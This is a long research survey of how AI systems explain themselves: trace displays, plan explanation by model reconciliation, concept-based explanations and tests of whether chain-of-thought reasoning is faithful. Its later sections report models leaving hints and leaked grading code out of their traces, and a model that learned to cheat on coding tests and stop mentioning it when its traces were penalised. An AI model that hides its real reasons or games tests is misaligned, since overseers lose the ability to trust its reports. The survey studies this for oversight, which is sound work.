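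This took effort, and ratings of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. One person felt they were making small and big decisions at once, and another described a loop in which each suggestion led to another before they had dealt with the last. The decisions also had to suit the person. A designer with no coding background had no use for details of an algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got its font and spacing. Many participants said they watched Sidecar instead of the code in the main window, so they may have missed problems that Sidecar didn't select. Since the researchers didn't measure the quality of the videos and apps, the evidence for the benefits is mostly participants' own impressions.

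Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured scrutiny more directly in *Agentic Path Maps*. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, which lowers the price. The teacher checks the price against the website and it matches, but she or he still has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The agent's record of its actions is accurate, but the teacher needed to know that the agent had made a choice about residency. After the agent finishes, a path map shows such choices and the results that other choices would have produced.

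The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington, tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. One task was about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the other about whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. Reasonable analysts can get positive or negative results from either dataset, depending on choices such as which other factors they control for. For one task, participants saw a single analysis by an AI agent, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, in a grid showing which choices led to which result.

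Participants stated their belief before and after, and the researchers calculated how much weight they gave to the extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

If someone expects no effect, sees an effect of 10 and changes their estimate to 6, they have given the result a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, this weight fell by about 0.28, and their beliefs ended up closer to the middle of the range. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses, and rated the task 0.67 points and the display 0.41 points more demanding on a nine-point scale.

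Few people would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific change to the analysis. Three alternatives may be enough, since showing nine had only a small and uncertain additional effect.

The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday use than in the study, because a real agent won't always return the most extreme result available. The alternatives in the study also came from a set prepared by expert analysts, and an agent that had to find its own might miss the one that matters. It would also have to run each extra analysis, which costs money. A list of results also lets people pick the one they like, and one participant did choose the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

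### Matching the display to the task

Plain steps in order are the best choice for checking a short solution, on current evidence. An expandable diagram takes less effort for getting an overview of a trace hundreds of lines long, as long as the original text is a click away. Neither would have helped the teacher at the aquarium, who needed to see one assumption and what would change without it. Users need to see such assumptions before the agent does something expensive or irreversible. Otherwise, a short list during or after the work interrupts them less. Each added item takes time to read, so the display has to leave out decisions that the user is happy to delegate.

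Developers can't find the right display just by asking which one people like. All but one of the people who tried *ReTrace* preferred a diagram to raw text, but the diagrams didn't make them better at judging the answers. In the six-format study, the favourite was one of the worst for locating errors. People do sometimes prefer a display that helps them, and two-thirds of participants preferred the path maps that made them less dependent on a single result. But people can only judge a display by what they notice while using it, such as how organised it looks and how tiring it is to read. They usually don't know when they've overlooked an error, so they can't count it against the display.

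## Explaining in the user's own concepts

Even a clear display helps little if it tells users what they already know or uses words they don't understand. A commander who knows about the broken lift but not the blocked corridor needs to hear about the corridor. Researchers in automated planning have worked out mathematically which facts a particular listener needs. They had to assume that the system knows what the listener believes and that the two share a vocabulary. Later work has tried to relax both assumptions.

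### The smallest sufficient correction

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines model reconciliation using two models of the same task, the system's (S) and the user's (U). Each model lists the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and is infinite if the plan wouldn't work in M. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

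The system picks the best plan in its own model, so C(π, S) = C*(S). The plan puzzles the user if something else looks cheaper, so that C(π, U) > C*(U). An explanation, E, is a set of corrections, each of which changes one item in the user's model to match the system's. It is complete if

C(π, U + E) = C*(U + E)

In other words, once the user accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better. The system should give the smallest explanation that achieves this.

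Suppose three routes lead to a room, measuring 10, 14 and 20 metres. A robot's commander thinks all three are open, but debris blocks the first two, so the robot takes the 20-metre route.

| What the robot reports | Shortest route in the commander's model | Extra length of the robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m | 10 m |
| The 10-metre route is blocked | 14 m | 6 m |
| The 14-metre route is blocked | 10 m | 10 m |
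| Both are blocked | 20 m | 0 m |

If the robot reports only the first blockage, the commander will wonder why it didn't take the 14-metre route. If it reports only the second, she will still expect the 10-metre one. She needs both facts and no others. Her map may also be wrong about a staircase in another wing, but correcting that would only give her more to read.

A smaller explanation can be enough if the commander asks a narrower question. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version where the user names the alternatives they had in mind, and the explanation only has to show that the plan is at least as good as those. If the commander asks why the robot didn't take the 10-metre route, telling her about the first blockage fully answers her question. She may then ask about the 14-metre route.

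Finding the smallest explanation can take a lot of computation. Twenty differences between the models can be combined in over a million ways, and testing each combination means finding the best plan in the resulting model. The 2017 algorithm starts from the user's model and tries smaller sets of corrections first. To save time, it gives priority to corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects.

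The smallest explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this will think the robot doesn't need to tuck its arm before carrying a block across the room. Telling them that the robot can't move with its arm out is enough. But if they later hear that the torso must also be down, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. The researchers call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation is that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it. A monotonic explanation is never shorter than the smallest complete one, so the better choice depends on how long the person will work with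 the robot.

The definition assumes that users can work out the best plan from what they believe. This is reasonable when there are three routes, but in a building with forty corridors, a commander could have a perfect map and still not see why the robot's route is the shortest.

### Acting as expected or explaining

The robot can avoid explaining altogether by doing what the user expects. Sreedharan and colleagues measure how explicable a plan is by its distance, D, from the closest plan the user expects:

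explicability of π = −(smallest D(π, π′) over all expected plans π′)

Any score that rises as this distance falls would also work. D can compare the actions in the two plans or just their costs. If D is the difference in cost and the commander expects the shortest route, the last column of the table above gives the distance, which is 10 before the robot reports anything and 0 after it reports both blockages.

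Expected behaviour may be expensive or impossible, while explanations take time to give and to understand. Sreedharan and colleagues combine these considerations in one quantity for the robot to minimise:

α × (cost of the plan) + β × (cost of the explanation) + γ × (penalty for whatever still looks odd)

The weights α, β and γ depend on the situation. For example, β should be high if the commander is busy or the radio link is poor.

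Suppose the robot can also clear debris, and the commander sees only which route it takes. Clearing the 10-metre route takes as much effort as driving 15 metres, and clearing the 14-metre route takes as much as driving 8 metres. Each reported fact carries a penalty of b, and α and β both equal 1. Nothing may still look odd to the commander after the explanation.

| Robot's choice | Cost of the plan | Facts to report | Total cost |
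|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and take the 10-metre route | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Clear and take the 14-metre route | 22 | 1 | 22 + b |
| Take the 20-metre route | 20 | 2 | 20 + 2b |

If b is below 2, the robot should take the long route and explain. If b is above 3, it should do what the commander expects. If b is between 2 and 3, it should compromise by clearing the 14-metre route and reporting that the 10-metre one is blocked.

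### Testing the explanations on people

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in a mock search-and-rescue task. They first asked 22 people to play the robot. Each person saw 12 plans drawn on an accurate map, along with a teammate's outdated map. For each plan, they marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available.

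Twelve participants had no other instructions, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones. So people can produce the explanations the theory recommends, but they don't necessarily do so when there is no penalty for extra information. Some also added other remarks, such as comparing the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative.

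In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's plan and a map that might be outdated, and had to say whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which appeared as corrections on the map. They could skip a map without losing points.

People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly, and most said that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. Their correct judgments are better evidence than the ratings alone, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The plan was always the best one when someone received a complete explanation, so a person who always agreed with the robot would have been right in those cases. The incomplete explanations, which corrected only facts about the actions in the plan, were a stricter test.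 On a few maps they showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best, and people usually noticed the difference.

The study also measured the trade-off between explaining and acting as expected. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one. Plans that matched the participant's expectations needed none but cost 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time, perhaps because they weren't sure they had found the best route themselves. That would fit the concern that people are not perfect planners.

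### Finding out what the user believes

The researchers drew both maps, so their robot knew what each participant believed. A real system has to find this out, and watching the user isn't enough. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's behaviour shows how they would do a task themselves, not how they expect the robot to do it.

One solution is to keep a list of things the user may or may not believe. Suppose the robot is sure that the commander doesn't know about the blockage on the 10-metre route, but thinks there is a 70% chance that she knows about the one on the 14-metre route. Reporting only the first blockage has a 70% chance of being enough. Reporting both always works, but will probably tell her something she already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this can annoy people and make them trust the robot less. The robot could instead ask whether she knows about the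 second blockage and report it only if she doesn't.

If the robot is unsure whether the user holds each of ten beliefs, there are 1,024 possible user models, but it only has to check two of them. In the most permissive model, every uncertain condition makes plans easier to carry out, and in the strictest, every one makes them harder. A plan that is best in the permissive model and still possible in the strict one is best in all the others too.

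A developer can also explain plans without modelling users' beliefs. In another method from Sreedharan and colleagues, people see a robot's plans along with various facts about the robot, and mark which steps make sense to them. Software learns to predict these marks, then searches for the set of facts that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step of a new plan make sense. This works only if later users' mental models are similar to those of the people who marked the steps.

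*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer a user's mistaken belief from their question. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model extracts the object and the action from the question and checks them against the robot's records. The robot may have no record of such cups, may not have detected this one, may not have learned to grasp, or may have a record that something else has to happen first. It reports the first mismatch it finds. If there is none, it says that it can grasp the cup.

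The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its records. This matters because ordinary model reconciliation treats the system's model as the truth. If the search-and-rescue robot had mistaken a shadow for debris, an explanation that was perfect by the formal definition would have replaced the commander's correct belief with a wrong one. Letting users overwrite the robot's records has the opposite risk, since the user may be wrong.

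The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times. It was right every time about objects missing from the robot's records, but only 79% of the time about unmet conditions for an action. Some errors came from vocabulary. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92%. The researchers ran no tests with users, so it isn't known whether the explanations improve anyone's mental model.

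A robot that guesses wrong about the user may leave out a correction they needed, repeat what they already know, or answer a question they didn't ask. The user will often notice and ask again. The mistake is harder to notice when the user and the robot use the same word for different things.

### Putting a model's reasons into human concepts

Many AI systems have models made of numbers rather than facts such as "the corridor is blocked", and someone has to translate those numbers before they can be used to correct a user's beliefs. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture of a red sports car as "positive". Highlighting the pixels that mattered most would show that the classifier responded to the car, but not whether it did so because the object was a car, was red or was sporty. A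 user who doesn't know which can't predict how the classifier will label a red bicycle.

Concept-based explanations use words like "red" and "car." One way to produce them is to locate a human concept in a trained model. A researcher collects pictures with and without the concept and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using the numbers the model computes internally for each picture. The researcher can then test how much the concept contributes to the model's answers.

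Alternatively, a developer can build the concepts in. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input for each concept, then calculates its answer from those scores alone. Often the last step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ...

Here m is how strongly a concept is present and w is how much it counts. If an apple scores 0.9 for redness, with a weight of 2, and 0.5 for softness, with a weight of 1, its ripeness score is (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.5) = 2.3. The explanation is the calculation itself, so a user can see how the score would change if the apple were less red.

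All this depends on the model's "redness" matching what the user means by the word. Marconato and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person with a knob for each human concept, watching the model's numbers as they turn the knobs. They can safely name one of these numbers "size" if it doesn't change when they turn any other knob while size stays fixed, and if it consistently rises or consistently falls as size increases. If the number also responds to brightness, or rises and then falls as objects get bigger, the name will mislead people.

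Training a model on correctly labelled concepts doesn't guarantee that it will use them as the user understands them. Marconato and colleagues describe an example of this problem, called concept leakage, in which models were trained to record a figure's shape and size but not its position. Another model could use these two values to predict which corner the figure was closer to with better than chance accuracy, even though they should contain no information about position. A user who heard that the second model had relied on "size" would misunderstand what it was doing.

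The right concepts also depend on the user. A colour-blind person, for example, may not be able to use an explanation based on red and green. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore start from concepts the user supplies. They illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to reach a key without touching a skull. The user names concepts such as "the skull is on the left" and gives examples of screens where they do and don't apply. The system then trains a classifier to recognise each concept.

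Suppose the user asks why the character jumps over the skull instead of walking left. The system can determine from the game software that walking left would fail, but it has to explain why in the user's terms. It starts by treating every concept as a possible requirement for walking left, then tries the action in many situations and rules out any concept that is absent when the action succeeds. It can then report that the character can walk left only when the skull is not on the left. If no concept explains the failure, the user's vocabulary is missing something, and the system can ask for more concepts.

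The number of concepts in an explanation also matters. In a 2023 paper, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues reported tests of how people used concept-based explanations of image classifiers. Existing methods could use hundreds of concepts or more, but the researchers put the practical limit for people at 32 or fewer. A complete and accurate list of concepts can therefore be too long to help the reader.

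### Relevant reasons and convincing stories

One way to shorten an explanation is to keep only the reasons the user would consider relevant. In 2023, Vivian Lai and colleagues proposed learning what people consider relevant from a small sample of their input, then using that to select from the model's reasons. If a system judges whether a film review is positive, the explanation might keep the word "dull" and leave out the director's name.

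In experiments, selective explanations showed promise for reducing over-reliance on the AI and improving people's decisions. But some of the benefit seemed to come from letting people give their own input, rather than from the selection. Someone who has just thought about which words matter may read the next review more carefully, regardless of what the system shows.

A filter that keeps only what users consider relevant could also remove what they most need to know. If the film classifier has learned to rate one director's films highly, the user needs to know that the director's name influenced the result, even though it shouldn't have.

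Another approach turns a list of reasons into a story. Also in 2023, David Martens and colleagues gave a language model the importance scores behind a prediction and had it turn them into a short narrative. Over 90% of the general readers they surveyed found the narratives convincing. The survey measured plausibility, and readers could be just as convinced by a good story about the wrong reasons.

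The researchers also tested comprehension. For predictions about credit, people answered significantly more questions correctly with the narrative than with the scores alone. This is better evidence that narratives help, because the questions had right answers, but it doesn't show that readers could predict what the credit model would do with a new applicant. A language model may also add reasons to the narrative that the scores don't support. For example, the scores may show that a long employment history raised someone's credit rating, but they don't show that the credit model took it as a sign of reliability.

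### Concepts that have no human word

Every method so far assumes that human concepts can express what the system is doing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that they often can't. People and AI systems divide up the world differently, and even a concept they seem to share may differ between them. For example, researchers named a single unit in an OpenAI language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but the name encourages people to assume that the unit follows the human idea of sentiment in every case.

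Marconato and colleagues address this problem by testing whether a familiar name fits. Hewitt and colleagues suggest using a new word, which would remind people that they don't yet know what it means. A useful new word would be specific enough to inform but general enough to apply in many situations. People could combine it with ordinary language, for instance by asking for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short.

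Researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example paired a request containing the word with a response to prefer and one to avoid, so the word came to mean whatever distinguished the preferred responses from the others.

The researchers used two of their new words to teach Gemma human concepts, one for keeping to a requested length and the other for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten attempts. When the request included the word for variety, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

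Only the third word went in the other direction. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word to mean the kind of response it scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals, so the word had captured something about its standards. But the effect was modest. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for the "extremely not good" ones.

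One objection is that a long enough description in existing words could express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it might, but compare this to having no word for a house and having to describe one every time. They expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen once models can do things that people can't, though others expect it to close as models improve.

The experiments show that new words can help people control a model, but not yet that the words help people understand it, because nobody tested whether users could predict Gemma's scores after learning its word for "good". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Someone still has to work out what the word means, presumably from examples and descriptions in ordinary language.

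### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They searched its internal representations for concepts, keeping only those that were new compared with human games and that another program could learn from example positions.

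They then worked with four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues note that each had won a world championship title of some kind. The players tried to solve chess puzzles based on the concepts, saw how AlphaZero would play those positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

This tested understanding rather than persuasion, since the players had to find the moves themselves in positions they hadn't seen. But there were only four players, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from practice. They were also among the people best prepared to learn such ideas. The results don't show whether an ordinary club player could learn the same concepts, or whether the method would work in a field where answers are harder to check than in chess.

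The teaching also used positions and moves rather than new vocabulary. A shared word for an idea would help players discuss it, but they could apparently start learning it without one.

### Teaching through dialogue

The grandmasters all learned from fixed examples, while a human tutor would have noticed what each found difficult. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should act like such a tutor and teach users about the models themselves. The model would keep track of what a user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The user's mental model of the system would improve as the conversation went on.

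Their main idea from education research is the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. In one of their imagined examples, a chess tutor based on AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a new concept under a made-up name, sets puzzles at the right level and answers questions about it.

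This would remove one weakness of model reconciliation, because the system wouldn't need a model of the user's beliefs in advance. Each answer would reveal more about them. The commander could say that she still doesn't see why the robot avoided the 14-metre route, and that would show which fact she was missing.

A conversation may also miss important parts of a model's behaviour, because it covers only what the user and the model bring up. Kim and colleagues therefore don't recommend relying on conversation for safety-critical checks, especially if the model may be deceptive. They suggest that experts could question a model while altering its internal workings, and look for where its explanation doesn't match what happens.

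The proposal is hard to evaluate, since two people may have completely different conversations with the same system. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the learners. But when Borchers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play chemistry students, it overestimated how often students would get the next step right. A tutor that did well with such simulated students might move too fast for real ones. Having people predict the system's behaviour on new cases before and after the lesson would be a more reliable test.

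## Whether the displayed reasoning is what produced the answer

A tutor that explains a model in the user's own terms is useful only if what it teaches is true. If an assistant gives reasons that had no effect on its answer, the user learns a false account of how it works and may predict its behavior wrongly. A reasoning trace comes before the answer but may not have produced it, just as a manager can list pros and cons after she has privately made up her mind. Researchers have several tests for whether a trace is faithful, and each can miss problems that another would catch.

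### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that is likely to sway the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of solved questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

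Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in April 2025. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another put the answer in fake metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found. Some hints were right and some were wrong. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked the trace for any mention of it. Leaving aside a correction for answers that would have changed by chance, the score was

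faithfulness = (answers switched to the hinted option, with the hint mentioned) / (all answers switched to the hinted option)

Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying kinds of hint, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful traces were on average much longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. Traces also tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

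Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that if the model relied more on its trace, the trace would also become more faithful. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

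Anthropic's example is a question about whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity raises the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Next time, the model would warn against whatever the new hint pointed to, but a reader of the argument would conclude that it has odd beliefs about diet and expect it to warn against fish again.

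If a hint the model used is missing from its trace, the trace is incomplete, but the rest of it may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) makes this objection to the hint test. A hint can work through the trace without appearing in it, for instance by leading the model to search harder for arguments in favour of one option. The paper also found that models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when given a larger token budget. Passing the test, meanwhile, shows only that a model disclosed one artificial kind of influence. Anthropic also acknowledges that its questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, so the models had little need to include their actual reasons in it.

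### The same test on newer models

When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 on thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic, every model still switched to the hinted option in some cases. Anthropic's safety reports had therefore been wrong to state that its later models had largely stopped using such hints, which would have made the test useless. The newer Claude models did switch less often than the 2025 ones, especially when the hint was wrong.

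All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint they had followed than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap probably arises because a model given a right hint may work out the answer itself and then have no reason to mention the hint. After the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the gap fell to 19 points. OpenAI's models seem to have become less open about using hints. GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed. The GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they followed wrong hints more often than most models.

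The researchers could not reproduce the 2025 figures for R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported and seemed much more open about them. *Lie to Me* (2026), a separate replication on open models, got similar results. Some of the difference comes from which language model judges whether the traces are faithful. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave R1 a score close to Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same traces a much higher one.

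One case on which the judges disagreed shows why it is hard to decide whether a trace is faithful. R1 was asked what to do when a competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin. In its trace, R1 repeatedly concluded that doctors should respect her refusal. It also noted that some leaked grading code listed seeking a court-appointed guardian as the answer, and that it shouldn't rely on this. R1 then answered that doctors should seek a guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 called the trace faithful because R1 had mentioned the code and then followed it. Claude 3 Opus called it unfaithful because R1 had argued against using the code. The response R1 wrote after the trace defended seeking a guardian on grounds of caution and didn't mention the code, so someone who read only the response couldn't have found the real reason.

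### Editing or cutting the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a trace calculates 6 × 7 = 42 and is about to add 8. A researcher changes the 42 to 45 and lets the model continue. If the model answers 53, it used the edited number.

If it still answers 50, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the text, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it, as a careful reasoner should. An unchanged answer after deleting a step is also ambiguous, because long traces often repeat results and the model may get the deleted one from elsewhere in the trace. The model also didn't write the edited trace, so its response may not reflect how it normally works.

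In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied widely from task to task, so a model may depend on its reasoning for one kind of question and hardly use it for another. On most of the tasks, larger models depended on it less than smaller ones. Filler text of the same length did not help the models tested, so the benefit of their reasoning came from more than the extra computing time. Some newer models do benefit from filler text, so it is harder to rule out that their reasoning helps only by giving them more computing time.

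*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) distinguishes contextual tests, such as hints and edits, which change what the model reads, from parametric tests, which change the model itself. In a 2025 parametric test, researchers made a model unlearn the content of a single reasoning step and checked whether it still gave the same answer. Unlearning avoids the problem of steps being repeated in the trace because it removes the information from the model, but it may also damage related knowledge.

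### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Stopping a model's reasoning after each sentence and making it answer immediately shows when it arrives at its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* did this with several small open models, collecting answers from before any reasoning through to the end of the trace. If all the answers are the same, the reasoning never changed the model's answer.

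Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. When it did, it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The table compares it with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length. The table excludes changes that lasted only a few sentences.

| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B (%) | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Tokens written after the last change, Qwen3-4B (%) |
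|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0 | 63.6 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 14.6 | 51.8 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 97.3 | 44.7 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 96.1 | 56.6 |

The 32% depends heavily on which tasks are averaged. Choosing a tool from a list takes little thought, and the models nearly always stayed with their first choice. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on more than three-quarters of the problems, so the reasoning clearly mattered there. But even in mathematics, about half of the text came after the last change. On three much harder sets of questions, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, the share was between 32% and 67%.

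The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to recognise when the current answer would be the final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Stopping earlier lowered accuracy further. In mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered it by about four points, so the model was still correcting mistakes in a little of the later text.

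The title overstates the evidence. If a researcher makes a model answer halfway through its reasoning, that answer may be only its best guess so far, and with four options to choose from, it will sometimes match the final answer by luck. The remaining text could be a real check that found no errors, like adding up a bill a second time. But a reader can't tell from the trace which parts changed the answer, and a confident argument near the end may well have come too late to affect it.

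### Whether the words in a trace mean what they say

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues, more radically, that a trace can make a model more accurate without describing how the model reaches its answer, and that calling this text "thinking" encourages people to read meaning into it.

Their main experiment, published in 2025 as *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch on examples that each contained a maze, a trace and the correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded which squares it considered and in what order. Each line of a trace had an exact meaning, so a program could check whether the trace was valid. Nobody can reliably do this for pages of reasoning in English.

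Models trained with these traces solved many more mazes than models trained on the paths alone, but they often found the right path after writing an invalid trace. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched examples did about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The mismatched traces can't have helped by correctly showing how to solve the mazes they were paired with.

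Results from a model trained only on mazes may not apply to one trained on much of the internet. The small models had to learn what the lines of a trace meant from the same examples that taught them to solve mazes, while a large model already uses words like "therefore" and "divide" in mostly sensible ways. The experiment shows that traces can help without being meaningful and that correct answers are not evidence of valid traces, but it can't show that DeepSeek R1 or Claude uses its traces this way.

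Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a more generous view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, arguing that language models' imitation of how people think out loud is itself a form of reasoning. On their account, a model builds on its own text by trying an approach, correcting errors, and continuing from the corrected version. They accept that this reasoning is brittle because models lack common sense and experience of the world. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), who proved that the kind of network behind language models can solve more types of problem when it writes intermediate steps than when it has to answer at once.

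The proof shows that intermediate text can be necessary for reaching the answer, but that text could be a code that only looks like English. Whether the steps have the consequences they appear to have therefore matters more to a user than whether the process deserves to be called reasoning. The editing test can check this for a particular trace. If changing 42 to 45 changes the final answer by 3, the number means what the reader thinks it means.

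### How writing for the reader can widen the gap

Readers can reward a model for an explanation that sounds right, but they usually can't see whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Kempt and Lavie describe a common stage of training in which people rank solutions by their quality and logical coherence, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. If one trace shows that the model guessed and another gives a neat argument for the same correct answer, people will probably prefer the second. Training for legibility carries the same risk whenever the reward depends on how the text reads and not on what it leaves out.

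Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found an extreme version of this in 2025. Their model's traces often openly described plans to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without writing a working program. When they trained the model with a penalty for traces that revealed such plans, it cheated less at first. With enough training, it went back to cheating but stopped writing about it, so the traces became less informative about what it was doing.

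People are not good at telling whether displayed reasoning is what produced the answer. Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg (2025) showed people reasoning text and asked which of four earlier steps had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the correct answers by removing steps and measuring the effect. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most participants agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. They may have agreed because they relied on how an argument of that kind would normally go, which plausible text imitates well.

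Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A person will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model correctly answers that they can't, its explanation was misleading about the model, even though it sounded sensible and the answer about eagles was right. The researchers found that explanations from the language models of the time often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations didn't lead to more accurate ones. Giving users explanations they like is therefore not a reliable way to improve their mental models.

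A reasoning summary can leave out information in addition to what the trace already omitted. If the trace mentions a hint in 39% of cases, as R1's did in 2025, and the summary keeps four out of five of those mentions, the user learns about the hint in about 31% of cases (0.39 × 0.8). The summary could also do worse, because a summariser might drop an odd remark about grading code as a digression. Or it could add something false, as when Gemini labelled R1's repeated sum a correction.

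Researchers need both the reasoning trace and its summary to measure what the summary loses. Outsiders have only the summaries for the leading commercial models, so when a GPT-5.6 summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. With open models, researchers could plant a hint, keep only the traces that mention it, and count how many of their summaries also mention it. A user-aligned explanation departs from the real reasons by design if it puts the commute first when the price determined the answer.

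### Predicting a model from an incomplete account

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. A weather forecaster who says low pressure caused the rain omits nearly everything about the atmosphere, but her listeners can better guess tomorrow's weather. By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps people predict what the model will do in new cases.

Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. A model answered a question about health, business or ethics and explained its answer. A second language model then had to predict the first one's answer to a slightly different version of the question, either with or without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

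gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

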